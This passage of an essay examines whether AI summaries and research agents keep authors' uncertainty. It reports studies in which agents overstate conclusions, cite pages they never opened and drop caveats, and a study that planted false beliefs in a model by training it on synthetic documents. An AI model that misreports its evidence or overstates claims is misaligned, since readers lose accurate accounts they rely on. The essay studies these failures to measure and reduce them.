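Most of the errors overstated certainty, and models made a statement less certain only about 2% of the time. The models did worse when writing for patients, who are the least able to check the summaries.

These figures are a rough guide to hedges like "possible", because about a third of the marked passages are plain negations such as "no evidence of". They are also rough because a program marked the passages, and reviewers judged 82% of a sample correct. The improvement from the extra instruction is more reliable, since both conditions used the same documents. The instruction may have worked where the request for accuracy failed because it told the models what to keep, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

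When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify single statements by level of certainty, it was right 78% of the time, so failing to recognise hedges is not the only reason models drop them.

Machine summaries may be especially likely to drop informal hedges. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined machine-shortened transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos. Shortening removed conversational expressions of doubt, while formal ones stayed level or increased slightly. Epistemic-status notes are often conversational ("pretty confident", "thinking out loud"), so summaries may drop them too, although findings from spoken Japanese may not apply to English forum posts.

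Some hedges may be gone before anyone summarises the text. *SciZoom* (2026) found that words like "may" and "suggest" became 23% rarer in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use, falling from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. Authors letting models edit their drafts could explain the drop, but so could other changes in the field.

### Research agents that don't open the page

A reader may also ask an AI agent to research a question and get a report that cites several forum posts. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested seven such systems, including ones built on 2026 models, in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They define "smoothing" as stating a conclusion that has some support in the cited documents but is stronger or broader than they justify.

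To measure it, they had one model search the cited documents for evidence for each conclusion, and another search for anything that limited or contradicted it. A third model scored each conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). On one set of research questions, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more ranged from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 93% for Gemini Deep Research, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 60%. Claude models had been the most faithful in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, so a good record on single summaries doesn't guarantee a good research report.

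The exact shares depend heavily on the scoring model. A person who scored 73 of the conclusions agreed with only 62% of the model's scores of 3 or more.

Some agents did not open most of the pages they cited. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of them, and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters. Many epistemic-status notes would fit in that space, but an agent sees one only if the excerpt happens to include it.

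Singha Roy and colleagues then gave these two models the full documents, instructions to match each claim to the evidence, or both. The table gives the share of conclusions that still scored 3 or more.

| What the model had | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

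Giving the model the caveat and also instructing it to keep it cut omissions by more than half. This makes sense because a model can't keep a caveat it wasn't given, and without the instruction it may still leave the caveat out to make the report read well.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) has a prompt that calls for "the authors suggest" rather than "the study proves", and for numbers with their units and statistical qualifiers. A similar prompt for forum posts could require the epistemic-status note, the scope of the claim, and every probability with its event and date. If the model followed it, the summary would include everything missing from Carlsmith's abstract.

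### Training on documents labelled false

A model can also repeat a claim from memory if the post was in its training data. The reader may then have no link to follow, and the model can repeat the post's stated uncertainty only if it learned that along with the claim.

In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on tens of thousands of invented documents, all supporting one false claim. Some of the claims they tested were plainly absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, and others were more plausible, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air. In one experiment, every document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and had been inserted to make models believe something false. A longer version of the notice also identified the false parts.

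The notices weakened the model's belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on its belief in the plausible ones. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the model easily found the notice and recognised that the documents were false, but it had still absorbed their contents. The researchers prevented this for every type of claim only when they trained the model on conversations instead of documents, with an instruction to pretend that the false information was true.

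An epistemic-status note appears in the same place as these notices and is much milder, which suggests that models may learn a speculative post's claims without learning that they were labeled speculative. But a forum post is usually one document among billions, whereas Slocum and colleagues repeated a single claim thousands of times. They also measured whether the model believed the claim, not whether it could remember the warning. A model that answered "Cotra guessed 2050 in a draft report" would have learned the label well enough for citation.

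Some evidence points the other way. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that models can learn which sources deserve more trust. Slocum and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models favour trustworthy-looking sources when their training data conflict. If so, a model might learn to discount posts whose notes express doubt, but only if other documents contradicted those posts.

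### Whose doubt a hedge expresses

When a machine summary contains "probably", the word may come from the author or from the model. Two studies suggest that a hedge the model added is a poor guide to how sure the model was.

*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on questions from seven datasets and recorded how often answers containing a given phrase, such as "fairly certain", were right. Within one dataset, a phrase's past accuracy predicted its later accuracy with an average error of about 8 percentage points. Between datasets, the error rose to about 18 points. The ranking of phrases by accuracy also changed, so a phrase that signalled high accuracy on one subject could signal lower accuracy on another.

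A model might still use uncertainty phrases consistently to express its own confidence, even if that confidence is misplaced. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. They estimated a model's confidence by asking it the same question repeatedly and measuring how often the new answers contradicted the first. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5's phrases were off by an average of 0.11 within a dataset and 0.26 between datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro's were off by 0.08 and 0.12.

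Most models seemed to rank their phrases consistently, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging at all. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation between Gemini 2.5 Flash's rankings on different datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39. Readers can therefore learn more from whether a model hedges than from whether it used "possibly" or "probably".

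Asking a model for a percentage may not help. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes an earlier study in which models explained their reasoning and then stated their confidence, which averaged 94% regardless of the explanation's quality.

Both studies of hedging phrases used question answering, and a model may treat an author's hedges differently from its own. Still, a summary is easier to check if it names the person who is unsure. A reader can check "Christiano calls these best guesses" against his post, but can't tell whose doubt "takeover may have a 22% probability" refers to.

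### A test with real notes

No published study appears to have tested machine summaries of posts with epistemic-status notes. It would be fairly simple to run one.

Researchers could start with about 100 posts from LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum that have serious notes, and prepare four versions of each:

- the original, with the note at the top
- one without the note
- one with the same doubt inside the main claim
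- one with a note expressing much more confidence

Several models would summarise every version, both with a plain request and with an instruction to keep the author's doubts. The version without a note is needed because models add hedges of their own. If 50% of summaries expressed doubt with the note and 30% did so without it, the note would account for only 20 percentage points. The version with a confident note would show whether models respond to a note's content or only to its presence. With 100 summaries of each kind, the researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 60%.

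People who didn't know which version a summary came from could then score it. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has six questions they could use, including whether a summary omits hedges and whether it presents a speculative idea as an established fact. The scorers would also need to record scope, grounds and effort separately, since a summary can keep "fairly confident" and lose "in university groups". Other readers could estimate how likely the author thought the claim was, some from the post and some from the summary. Comparing their estimates would show whether the surviving words conveyed the author's confidence.

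An easier first step would be to compare the epistemic-status note with the SummaryBot comment on EA Forum posts that have both. This couldn't separate the author's hedges from the bot's, but it would give the first count of how often a note appears in the summary at all.
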